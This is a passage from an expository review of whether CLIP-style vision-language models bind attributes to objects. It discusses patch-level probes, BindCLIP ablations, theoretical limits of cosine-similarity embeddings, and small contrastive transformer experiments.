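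Counting overlap as harm can also misclassify useful units. A unit that fired only for red squares would look entangled by this measure, because all its top images would contain both "red" and "square", but it would represent exactly the pairing that CLIP needs. A more direct test would be to record each unit's responses to red squares, red circles and blue squares separately, then ablate the units that respond to combinations.

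### Patches before the final vector

If crowding weakens the pairing of attributes with objects in the image embedding, the pairing may survive better in the patch tokens. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether the frozen encoder lacks this information or loses it when it collapses the patches into one global representation. It reports that, in tests on CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, probes focused on part of an image can recover the pairing. Some of the loss would then occur in the last step of the image encoder, before any comparison with text.

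*BindCLIP* (2026) changes the comparison between image and text by matching words to patches. To test what the matching contributes, the paper keeps the weight on each word and patch but removes the information about which word goes with which patch. Accuracy drops by 4.7 to 14.3 points on four kinds of spatial test and by at most 2.6 on the other four, which include replaced attributes and swapped roles. On ARO, the relation score falls by 0.97 points and the attribute score rises by 0.88. So the model gets ARO's attributes right without using the link between words and patches. Either it has another way to pair attributes with objects, or a model can pass ARO's attribute test without pairing them, as ChatGPT's score suggests.

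### Whether one vector can represent binding

A more pessimistic view is that no training could fix the problem, because a single vector compared by cosine similarity can't do everything we want. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests this view by assuming perfect encoders, which can place any image or text wherever it should go. It lists the conditions an ideal space must meet and looks for contradictions among them. One condition is that the vectors for two images must not point the same way if the images contain the same objects and attributes in different pairings. Uselis and colleagues interpret the paper as suggesting that recognising individual concepts conflicts with recognising whole objects, and they dispute that this conflict exists.

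There is no such conflict in a small world, at least. If "red cube", "blue sphere", "blue cube" and "red sphere" each have their own direction, perpendicular to the others, then a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is (1, 1, 0, 0), and so is its caption. The caption "blue cube and red sphere" is (0, 0, 1, 1), so its cosine with the picture is 0. The query "something red" can be (1, 0, 0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.5 with the picture, and a query for an absent colour would score 0. This arrangement needs a new direction for every colour-shape pair, and it doesn't address spatial relations or negation, which *Is CLIP ideal?* also requires.

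Multiplication avoids storing each pair separately. If red is 1 and blue is −1, and cube is 1 and sphere is −1, then the colours add up to 0 in both captions, and so do the shapes. Multiplying colour by shape within each object and then adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the red cube and blue sphere, and −1 − 1 = −2 for the blue cube and red sphere. The same rule applies to pairs that never occurred in training.

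Uselis and colleagues found that small models can learn something like this. They trained pairs of transformers from scratch with a contrastive loss and cosine similarity, on scenes of up to two objects written as sequences of tokens. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised unseen ones reliably after training on about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy jumped to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%. Across about 500 such models, the better a model handled unseen objects, the better a formula with products predicted its embeddings.

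These models had a much easier task than CLIP, because each query named a single object or property and the training data covered the combinations systematically. They show that binding is possible with cosine similarity, but not that a model could learn it from web captions. When the team fitted the same formula to CLIP's embeddings, it predicted which properties were present but almost never which belonged together.
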